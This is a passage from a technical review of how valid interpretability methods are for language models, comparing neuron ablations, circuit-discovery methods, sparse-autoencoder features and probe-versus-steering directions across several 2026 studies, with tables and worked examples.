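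But selection by activation can work. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used it successfully for grammar. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) applied it to three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They excluded the few neurons that are highly active on everything, then zeroed the 2 percent of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one domain. For English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, almost all the damage beyond what a random ablation caused fell on the intended domain.

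The same procedure separated school subjects much less well. Armstrong and colleagues call those results flat and report that damage to the intended subject was at most 2.4 times the damage to the others. That understates the separation, because their averages imply a ratio of at least 3.9 in one model. Even so, languages separated far better, so the choice of capabilities clearly affects the result. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, far more than Spanish and Chinese do.

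The remaining difference is in the tests. Jamaa and colleagues' models had to follow long stories or solve competition-style problems, then answer with a letter. An ablation that disrupted memory for the story or the choice of a letter would lower the scores even if it left theory of mind intact. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues found that activations at the end of multiple-choice prompts grouped by the model's predicted letter rather than by the question's content. But Jamaa and colleagues' benchmarks are quite unlike the stories they used to select what to ablate, which makes theirs the harder and in some ways better test of validity.

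These comparisons suggest that the selection rule and the tests are the more likely explanations, but nobody has varied them one at a time. To separate their effects, researchers could use each rule to select the same number of neurons in the four shared models, ablate them in the same way, and test each ablated model on both kinds of task.

### When two capabilities share a mechanism

If an ablation harms two capabilities, the researcher may have ablated the wrong parts of the model, or both capabilities may depend on the same parts. Armstrong and colleagues' code neurons are a likely example of a shared mechanism. Ablating them lowered accuracy on math word problems by 16 to 24 points more than a random ablation did, while for the Spanish neurons the difference was at most 4 points. The damage to mathematics would count as a failure of discriminant validity if code and mathematics were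 treated as separate capabilities, but as a success under Han and colleagues' grouping, which puts both in one domain.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether theory of mind supports pragmatic reasoning through a shared mechanism. Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, a listener may need to infer the speaker's beliefs to recognize a remark as ironic. If the two abilities share a mechanism, ablating it should impair both.

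They chose units by t-value, as Jamaa and colleagues did, but with 1,400 stories about false beliefs, strategic games, moral intent, and irony and deceit. They combined these in eight ways to get eight sets of units. In each of 20 models, they zeroed at most 1 percent of the units and, as a control, an equal number with t-values close to zero. The table gives their six predictions, with estimates averaged over models and sets of units. The estimates are on the scale of a regression, not in percentage points.

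| Prediction for ablating the theory-of-mind units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind accuracy falls | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| It falls more than with the control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatic accuracy falls | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| It falls more than with the control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on general language tests does not fall | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
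| Pragmatic accuracy falls more than general language accuracy | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The results support the first four predictions, but the sixth failed. Only about a quarter of the damage exceeds what ablating the control units caused. Tsvilodub and colleagues count the fifth prediction as supported because the drop in general language ability was not clearly different from zero. But the interval includes drops as large as the one for theory of mind, so the result doesn't show that general language ability was spared.

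The positive results come mainly from three of the eight sets of units, which are based on false beliefs and strategic games. Ablating the set based on games had the largest effects, but it also lowered accuracy on the general language tests. Ablating the units chosen with stories about irony and deceit did no more damage than ablating their controls. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, because these stories are the closest to pragmatic reasoning.

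Ablating the theory-of-mind units also harmed entity tracking, which the researchers tested by asking what was in each of several boxes. For most sets of units, ablation damaged entity tracking the most. Many false-belief stories require the reader to keep track of an object that someone moves, so the shared mechanism may be a general ability to remember where things are. That would not support the claim that the model reuses social reasoning.

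### What to predict before the ablation

Researchers have to write down what each explanation predicts before running an ablation, because any pattern of damage is easy to explain afterwards. Overlapping damage can be mistaken for evidence of a shared mechanism, and a lack of overlap for evidence of specialization. The main possibilities for Tsvilodub and colleagues' question would be as follows.

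| Explanation | Pragmatic tasks | Entity tracking | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared social reasoning | Harmed | Spared | Spared |
| Shared entity tracking | Harmed | Harmed | Spared |
| A part that every task needs | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed |
| Failed selection | No worse than with control units | No worse than with control units | No worse than with control units |

The tasks should have the same answer format and similar accuracies before ablation. Otherwise, accuracy on one task might not fall simply because the task is easier or doesn't require a letter as the answer. If theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share a mechanism, the reverse test should also show damage, so ablating units chosen for pragmatic reasoning should lower accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks.

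Claiming that an ablation spares a task requires a numerical limit on how far the task's score can drop. Researchers might count a task as spared if the 95 percent interval for its drop lies entirely below 3 points. A drop of 1 point with an interval from 0 to 2 would then qualify, but the same drop with an interval from −5 to 7 would not show whether the task was spared.

Benchmarks are another check, under Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion. If theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share a mechanism, their benchmark scores should also be closely related. An overlap that appeared only under ablation would be more likely to come from the method. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the two sets of scores across 48 models. Theory-of-mind accuracy also predicted pragmatic accuracy better than general language accuracy did, in regressions that included model size.

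## Are circuits specific to a task and stable across discovery methods?

Circuits made of attention heads and feedforward layers are neither specific to a task nor stable across discovery methods, at least in small models. Different methods tend to find different circuits for the same task, and a given method tends to find similar circuits across tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific to a task, but the neurons in them vary from one example to the next.

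In a matrix of circuits, the convergent value is the overlap between the circuits that two methods find for the same task. It should exceed the same-method value, which is the overlap between the circuits that one method finds for two different tasks.

### What an overlap of 0.25 can mean

Overlap is again the Jaccard index, but the units can be components, neurons or edges (the connections between components). Suppose a model has 100 components.

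| Circuit sizes | Shared | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 40 and 40 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 and 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The overlap is 0.25 in every row. The first pair shares four times as many components as two random circuits would, and the second shares no more than random circuits. In the third row, the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one, so 0.25 is the highest overlap possible for circuits of those sizes.

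The chance values come from a simple formula:

expected shared units = size of first circuit × size of second circuit / all units

For two circuits of 10 components each, this gives 1 shared component and a Jaccard similarity of 1 / (10 + 10 − 1), or about 0.05. The formula assumes that a method is equally likely to pick any component, and that assumption is often badly wrong.

### Two methods and six tasks

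*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) comes closest to filling in the circuit matrix that *Mechanistic Validity* left almost empty. Li and Subramani studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification (the name task), questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

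Li and Subramani used relevance patching and EAP-IG, a refined version of edge attribution patching. Both methods multiply the change in a unit's activation between two inputs by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the answer. They differ mainly in how they make the estimate. For each of 1,000 examples, Li and Subramani selected the top 10 percent of units. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of its examples.

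| Comparison | Overlap of components | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | Near 0 for most pairs |
| Different tasks, relevance patching | About 0.38 | Near 0 for most pairs |

The components clearly fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, even though the two methods are so similar that they should have agreed easily. The neurons do better. Their convergent overlap is 0.16, while random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by only about 0.01. For the components, chance overlap is about 0.05. Some of the neurons' success comes from addition, the only task on which the two methods' neuron circuits overlapped by more than 0.3.

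EAP-IG mostly selects feedforward layers, which explains much of the components' failure to distinguish tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 feedforward layers. Its EAP-IG circuits have about 23 components, nearly all of them feedforward layers. If the method had picked 23 of those 26 layers at random for each task, the expected overlap between circuits would be 0.79. The observed averages in the two Gemma models were 0.83 and 0.88, so knowing the task helps very little in predicting which components a circuit contains. If the baseline drew from all 234 components instead, the expected overlap would be 0.05, and the observed overlap would look like strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

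Circuits for different tasks may also overlap because the tasks share an answer format. With relevance patching, the component circuits for the color questions and the two sets of exam questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86. All three tasks have lettered answers, and the contrasting inputs changed only the order of the options. The circuits may therefore reflect how the model chooses a letter rather than how it retrieves the answer.

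### Specific or consistent, but not both

Li and Subramani also ablated each circuit and compared the damage across tasks:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The gap for components was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with relevance patching. The gap for neurons was 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively, in line with the selective damage Han and colleagues found when they ablated neurons. Mean ablation gave similar results to setting the units to zero.

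For a typical model and task, however, the task's neuron circuit covered only about 4 percent of an individual example's circuit with either EAP-IG or relevance patching. The task's component circuit covered 88.6 percent with EAP-IG and 78.4 percent with relevance patching. Li and Subramani also tested sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. These were about as specific as neurons, and their coverage of an example's circuit was also low, averaging 17 percent compared with 9 percent for that model's neurons.

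The name task shows that a researcher who keeps only the units that recur across examples can miss the ones that determine the answer. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ between examples. A circuit can therefore be stable because it captures what the prompts have in common.

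### Formal and functional language tasks

A stricter test of specificity is whether related tasks have more similar circuits than unrelated ones. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming plurals, with functional tasks, such as tracking objects and recalling capital cities. The study used EAP-IG to find circuits of edges in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit had to recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance on its task.

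They compared the circuits' parts and their effects. To compare effects, they ran one task's circuit on another task and calculated its faithfulness there.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Overlap barely distinguishes the groups. Nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance, but much of what the circuits shared was a set of connections between feedforward layers that appeared in every circuit. Removing these connections shrank the circuits by at least half, yet the median overlap over all pairs fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Differences in circuit size also limit how much some pairs can overlap. The agreement circuit had 0.71 percent of the model's edges and the circuit for a colored-objects task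 had 3.00 percent, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24.

Faithfulness separates the groups better than overlap does, and a cluster analysis based on it put all the formal tasks together. The separation was even clearer for circuits of components or neurons. Hanna and colleagues consider a circuit's effect a valid measure of similarity because overlap counts a crucial edge and a marginal one equally. But the median faithfulness between formal tasks was 0.11, so one formal task's circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. This is some evidence that the tasks use related mechanisms, but it is far from showing that a single circuit handles grammar.

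### Several good circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a task can have more than one circuit. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the name task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. Low overlap between the circuits found by two methods therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong.

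The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored 100 percent. They shared 96 edges, for an overlap of 4.1 percent. On eight other tasks, most of them grammatical, pairs of circuits that scored at least 91 percent overlapped by only 5 to 11 percent.

The 96 shared edges are about twice as many as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues call these overlaps close to chance. GPT-2 has about 32,500 possible edges in their analysis, so two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The circuits shared 96 even though the search penalized shared edges.

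Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against a common core. However, each circuit contained only about 3 percent of the edges, so 20 random circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges alone also scored over 90 percent on the name task. They look very much like a core, even if they are a tiny part of each circuit.

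Just three of those edges, which form a path from the input through the first feedforward layer and one attention head to the output, scored 86.7 percent. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 percent. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit that scored above 80 percent on the whole task, though it did find good circuits for each of the task's two name orders separately. The three edges are therefore important for a circuit that handles both orders, but the model can handle each order without them.

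### Different edges with the same effect

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and changes the words. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal hardly changes the output. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

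Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. A researcher looking only at the edges might conclude that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

To test this, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges' accuracy gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on their own band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches showed a similar pattern. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of edges recurred in all three searches for a band, but the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data.

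A transfer test like this is informative only if some circuits fail it. To check this, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, and used ablation to confirm that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their size. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the test can detect a difference in mechanism.

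When the researchers repeated the main analysis with subject-verb agreement, edges specific to one band were again 94 to 99 percent as useful on other bands. Varying the prompts in other ways also changes the edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of one task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject matter.

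### Unreliable searches or several implementations?

There is good evidence that the searches are unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that ACDC returns a different circuit if it examines a layer's attention heads in another order, even though the order is arbitrary. Edge attribution patching returned different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts. With a third method, the lowest overlap between runs on the name task was 0.06 when the circuit had to get the answer right. It was 0.34 when the circuit had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words, a stricter target that leaves fewer acceptable circuits.

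The two explanations are compatible, because an arbitrary choice can change the result only if the model contains more than one acceptable circuit. Both probably apply, but it is still uncertain whether the intact model uses several separate mechanisms, as Chen and colleagues believe, or one mechanism that researchers can cut out in many ways.

The ablation results favor a single mechanism whose surrounding edges are interchangeable. If the model had independent circuits for copying, removing one should leave the others working. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing a single circuit lowered accuracy to 0 percent in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44 percent in the rest. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit for the name task, 93 percent of the second circuit's edges remained, but accuracy fell to 46 percent. The few shared edges seem to matter much more than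 an overlap of 4 percent suggests. A more direct test would ablate several circuits separately and together, while keeping the edges they share.

This also affects how to judge a discovery method against a known circuit. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports that optimization-based methods recover much less of the hand-found circuit for the name task than its own method does, even when allowed to select 200 components. Those methods may have missed the mechanism or found another circuit that works, and we can't tell which from the number of components they recovered.

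### How the choice changes the convergent score

Researchers who compare circuits by their parts should first measure how closely circuits from repeated runs of the same method match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this for a copying task. The accuracies in the table are for circuits with the same number of edges.

| Pythia model | Overlap, repeated ACDC | Overlap, ACDC and EAP-IG | Accuracy, ACDC circuit | Accuracy, EAP-IG circuit |
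|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.60 | 42% | 24% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.42 | 92% | 15% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.32 | 96% | 9% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 93% | 6% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 88% | 2% |

In every model, the overlap between ACDC and EAP-IG circuits is about three quarters of the overlap between repeated ACDC searches. An overlap of 0.28 between the methods is therefore better than it looks, because repeated ACDC searches overlap by only 0.39. The methods agree fairly well on which parts belong to a circuit, but their circuits differ in effect because the EAP-IG circuits in the four larger models hardly work at this circuit size. Overlap alone can therefore understate or overstate how well the methods agree.

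Comparing circuits by effect can also mislead, because discovery methods look for circuits that perform the task. Any two successful circuits for addition will both be good at addition, so a convergent score based on that alone would be high almost by definition. The rule for isolating a circuit can inflate the score further. In the copying study, the edges found in all five conditions had accuracies of 0.12 to 0.62 alone, but 0.51 to 0.99 when the researchers also kept every other outgoing edge from the same components.

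A more informative score would compare how much ablating each circuit lowers accuracy on a range of tasks. The researcher would list the drops in accuracy for each circuit, subtract each task's average drop so that fragile tasks don't dominate, and correlate the lists. Suppose the adjusted drops on four tasks are 20, −5, −8 and −7 points for one method's addition circuit, and 15, −2, −9 and −4 for another's. These lists correlate at 0.98, even if the circuits share no edges and a convergent score based on overlap would be 0.

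Li and Subramani's experiments already include the necessary ablations. With six tasks and two methods, each model would have 6 convergent correlations, 30 between different tasks within a method, and 30 between different tasks across methods. The neuron circuits would have a reasonable chance of passing, but the component circuits found with EAP-IG probably wouldn't, because ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit.

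## Do probes, sparse-autoencoder features and interventions agree inside a model?

Linear probes and sparse-autoencoder features often detect the same concept in a model's activations, but neither reliably predicts what happens when researchers change those activations. Changing the activations along a direction that detects a concept well may have little effect on the output, and even when the output does change, the model may hardly depend on that direction in ordinary use. Most of the evidence concerns concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment, not capabilities.

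### How often the same features reappear

Two scores can't agree well if either is unreliable. Estimates of how many sparse-autoencoder features reappear after retraining with a different random seed vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30 percent of features were shared across seeds in a 131,000-feature autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4 percent of features had a unique match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that a GPT-2 feature reappeared in about 75 percent of other runs on average.

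The last two studies required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues first let several features match the same feature, but a one-to-one rule gave almost the same result, so the matching rule alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The studies also used different models and numbers of features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Removing the unstable features barely affected reconstruction, while removing the stable ones affected it much more, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same subspace, so two runs can represent the same part of the activations with different axes.

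A score based on several features may be more reliable than any single feature. A researcher who labels one feature "plural subject" may not find it again in the next autoencoder training run, but a classifier that uses 16 features might do equally well in both runs. To measure this reliability for the matrix, researchers could train several autoencoders for each language model, select features from each one separately, and correlate the scores across language models.

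### Noise in the scores themselves

The same autoencoder gets slightly different scores when researchers repeat an evaluation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran several common evaluations five times on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the seed.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a classifier on 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 |
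| Accuracy of a classifier on 5 features, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.003 |
| Success at changing a chosen attribute by editing features | 0.676 | 0.019 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 |

Targeted probe perturbation is meant to provide discriminant evidence. The researcher ablates the features whose removal most damages a probe for one class, then checks how much less this damages probes for other classes. With 50 features ablated, the noise was almost a quarter of the average score. With 500, the score fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin recommends against this evaluation.

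He also trained four variants of one autoencoder design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Among the less noisy scores, the rankings of four very different autoencoders had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants. The same problem could arise in a matrix computed from language models with nearly equal abilities.

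### Features compared with ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared classifiers trained on sparse-autoencoder features with five kinds of classifier trained on ordinary activations, across 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that scored best on validation data and then tested it. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the feature classifier on 14 datasets, but including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Feature classifiers also gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, they often did worse than logistic regression on the activations.

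Newer autoencoders have done little to change this. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier ones on SAEBench's probing tests but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations generated from known features, so wrong labels can't explain the gap between its probe and autoencoder results. Ordinary probes detected the most common features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

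These comparisons show which method is more accurate, but not whether the two would rank language models in the same order. Even if they did, their agreement would be weak evidence because the methods are so similar. Comparing them with interventions is a harder test.

### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Researchers usually find a feature by observing that its activity correlates with a behavior, and then ablate it or steer with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether that correlation predicts the effect of the intervention. They used four language models, each with an autoencoder, and eleven tasks. Because the tasks included addition, two-digit subtraction and recalling capital cities, the study is one of the few that concern capabilities directly.

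They predicted the effect of each ablation in two ways. The first used a linear probe, fitted across prompts, that related the feature's score at the final token to the log probability of the correct answer. The second used gradients calculated on each prompt. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient prediction had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the probe prediction in 17 to 35 percent.

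The probe's figures are below 50 percent partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The gradient's agreement with ablation is also less surprising than it looks, because a gradient already measures the response to a tiny intervention. Their agreement is therefore closer to reliability than to convergent validity.

Guo and colleagues trace the probe's errors to three sources. One is that other parts of the activation change along with the feature in ordinary text, while an ablation changes only the feature. In the simplest case, an activation contains two numbers that are always equal, and the model uses only the second. A probe on the first number would predict a large effect, but changing that number alone would not affect the output.

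Token position causes a similar error. The probe used only the final token, but the ablation removed the feature from every token except the first. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable effect according to the gradients but almost none according to the probe. Nearly all of these features were never active at the final token.

The response can also be curved, so that the slope across prompts differs from the slope at any particular prompt. An ablation makes a larger change on prompts where the feature is more active, so if the model is also more sensitive on those prompts, a prediction based on the average change will be wrong.

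The choice of features therefore affects the ablation score. Feature sets selected with gradients had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets selected by correlation, for every model and task. Researchers who select features by correlation could easily conclude that features and ablations disagree when they have ablated the wrong features.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared the features that contribute to a probe's score with those that contribute to the next token. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the output of feedforward layers. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features that supported only a toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any generated tokens. Ablating the features that supported only the next token changed every token but hardly affected the probe.

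Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation between representing a concept and generating text. But they chose the features separately for each prompt and excluded those that supported both, so some of the separation comes from how they selected features. Ablating the shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed 38 percent of the tokens. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's own features changed 25 percent of the tokens.

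### Steering one concept and measuring the others

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to the multitrait design in *From Isolation to Entanglement* because they measured four concepts together. They generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then trained probes and several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The results looked good when the researchers measured only correlations. Each probe was accurate for its own concept and close to chance for the others. Most features responded to a single concept, but a classifier generally needed about ten features to reach full accuracy. Probes identified the concepts better than features did, except when two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

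The researchers then steered the model with the feature that correlated most with each concept, and used probes on the final layer to measure the effect on all four:

selectivity = change in the target / sum of changes in the other concepts

The changes are absolute values, and the sum includes every category of the other concepts, such as past and present tense. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders, so the other concepts together changed more than the target did.

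Because the sum has about eight terms, a selectivity of 0.45 means that the target changes roughly 3.6 times as much as a typical other concept. Steering was therefore somewhat selective, but much less so than the correlations had suggested.

The side effects arose because each feature influenced several concepts, not because features interacted. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

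Selecting sparse-autoencoder features more carefully can improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for features in a Gemma 2 model whose activity matched the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept only those with a high estimated effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. The selected features steered almost as well as a fine-tuning method on AxBench, a steering benchmark where autoencoders had previously done poorly. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better.

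Selecting only features that affect the output builds in some of the agreement between detection and steering. However, Jørgensen and Hansen report that steering with features selected only by how well they matched the tags also tended to produce the labeled topics, so detection and steering can agree quite well for some concepts.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 higher on average for true sentences than for false ones, and the second has the same average for both. Within each group of sentences, each number has a variance of 1 and the numbers have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both rise with sentence length.

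The second number contains no information about truth by itself, but a probe can use it to correct the first for length:

probe score = first number − 0.9 × second number

Suppose the model's answer depends only on the first number. Steering along the probe's direction raises the first number, but part of the push goes into lowering the second. The mean difference, the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones, points entirely along the first number. The table compares pushes of equal length, assuming the numbers are normally distributed.

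| Direction | AUC as a probe | Change in the first number |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9), the best probe | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| (1, −0.45), a compromise | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The direction that works best as a probe works worst for steering here, because correcting for length improves detection but doesn't change the answer. The order could be different if lowering the second number also changed the answer, so only an experiment can show what a real model uses.

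### Detection and steering in three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran that experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment with Yelp reviews. Earlier work had mostly compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between them:

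direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference, scaled to length 1

Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, such as true and false answers, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-number example, λ = 0 gives the best probe, λ = 1 gives the compromise, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. The researchers express λ as a multiple of the average variance per dimension, τ. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, more than the number of examples, so the estimate of Σ is poor and a very small λ doesn't give the best probe.

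A strong push changes more of the model's behavior than a weak one, which would make an unequal comparison misleading. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences:

side effect = average KL divergence between the probabilities with and without steering

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each model and concept, the researchers compared all directions with the side effect held at the same small size. They measured steering by the change in the log probability of the true answer relative to the best false one, or of positive words relative to negative ones.

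The table gives the range of λ that performed about equally well for each purpose. The last two columns compare the steering effect at λ = τ, close to the best probe, with the steering effect of the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Relative effect at τ | With matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
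| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In every row, the best steering direction is closer to the mean difference than the best probe is. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89 when used as a probe.

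The mean difference is not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, a direction in between had a 27 to 56 percent larger effect. But the researchers had fitted the directions on longer review excerpts and steered on short extracts followed by "Overall, the experience was". When they used the same texts for both, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best ranges for probing and steering still differed in all six cases.

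Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They predicted that the best range for steering would lie further towards the mean difference, and it did in 59 of them. In 55, the two ranges did not overlap. The exception to the prediction was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered the model. The 60 combinations are far from independent, because they come from only three models and two concepts, but the pattern clearly doesn't depend on the choice of one particular layer.

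The researchers also transferred directions between the models, using linear maps fitted to unrelated text. The probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance, while the mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of their steering effect. The maps fit the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than the unrelated text, which may account for some of the loss in steering. The study didn't test sparse-autoencoder features, so its results for probes may not apply to them.

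### A direction that steers but is hardly needed

Steering and ablation can also give conflicting results for the same direction. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that seemed to represent whether an outcome was good or bad. A language model moved through a text maze until a wind carried it to a square worth +15 or −15 points. In half the episodes, the environment announced this outcome in advance.

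Li and colleagues use Campbell and Fiske's criteria explicitly. For convergent validity, they fitted the direction to outcomes reported as numbers and tested it on outcomes reported in words. It kept at least 87 percent of its above-chance AUC in every model. For discriminant validity, they checked whether the advance announcement mattered once the model knew the score. They found that it did, since a direction fitted to announced outcomes kept only 24 to 55 percent of its above-chance AUC on unannounced ones, even when the result was reported with the same number. The direction may therefore represent a remembered expectation as well as the outcome.

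In the main model, Qwen3-4B, steering along this direction changed 3.8 percent of actions, compared with at most 1 percent for each of eight control directions. But removing the direction barely changed the model's normal response to the announcement. The difference in actions between good and bad announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. The model may have the same information elsewhere, as in the earlier example of two nodes that both copy an input.

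Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference by 19 percent in the model trained on the maze, compared with 2 percent in the original. The agreement between steering and ablation can evidently vary between versions of the same model, which would lower their correlation across models.

### From concepts to capabilities

Probes and steering favor different directions for truthfulness and sentiment, which are properties of a text. The reason for this should also apply to arithmetic, which is an ability of the model, because it holds for any linear probe that exploits correlated variation. For example, a probe for whether a sum requires carrying might use the length of the numbers as a correction, in which case ablating or steering along its direction would partly change how the model represents length. For the ablation score, selecting parts of the model by their effect on separate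 questions would be safer than reusing the probe's weights.

One of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments tests something closer to a capability. They looked for a direction that separated factual questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, judged by six attempts at each. Steering with the probe's direction was 73 to 100 percent as strong as steering with the mean difference, a smaller gap than for truthfulness.

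Steering towards "unknown" raised the rate at which the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where they had been wrong and inconsistent. It rarely corrected an error, even when one of the other attempts had been right, and steering in a random direction corrected about as many. The labels also mixed ability with willingness to answer, because the models had declined most of the questions they never answered correctly.

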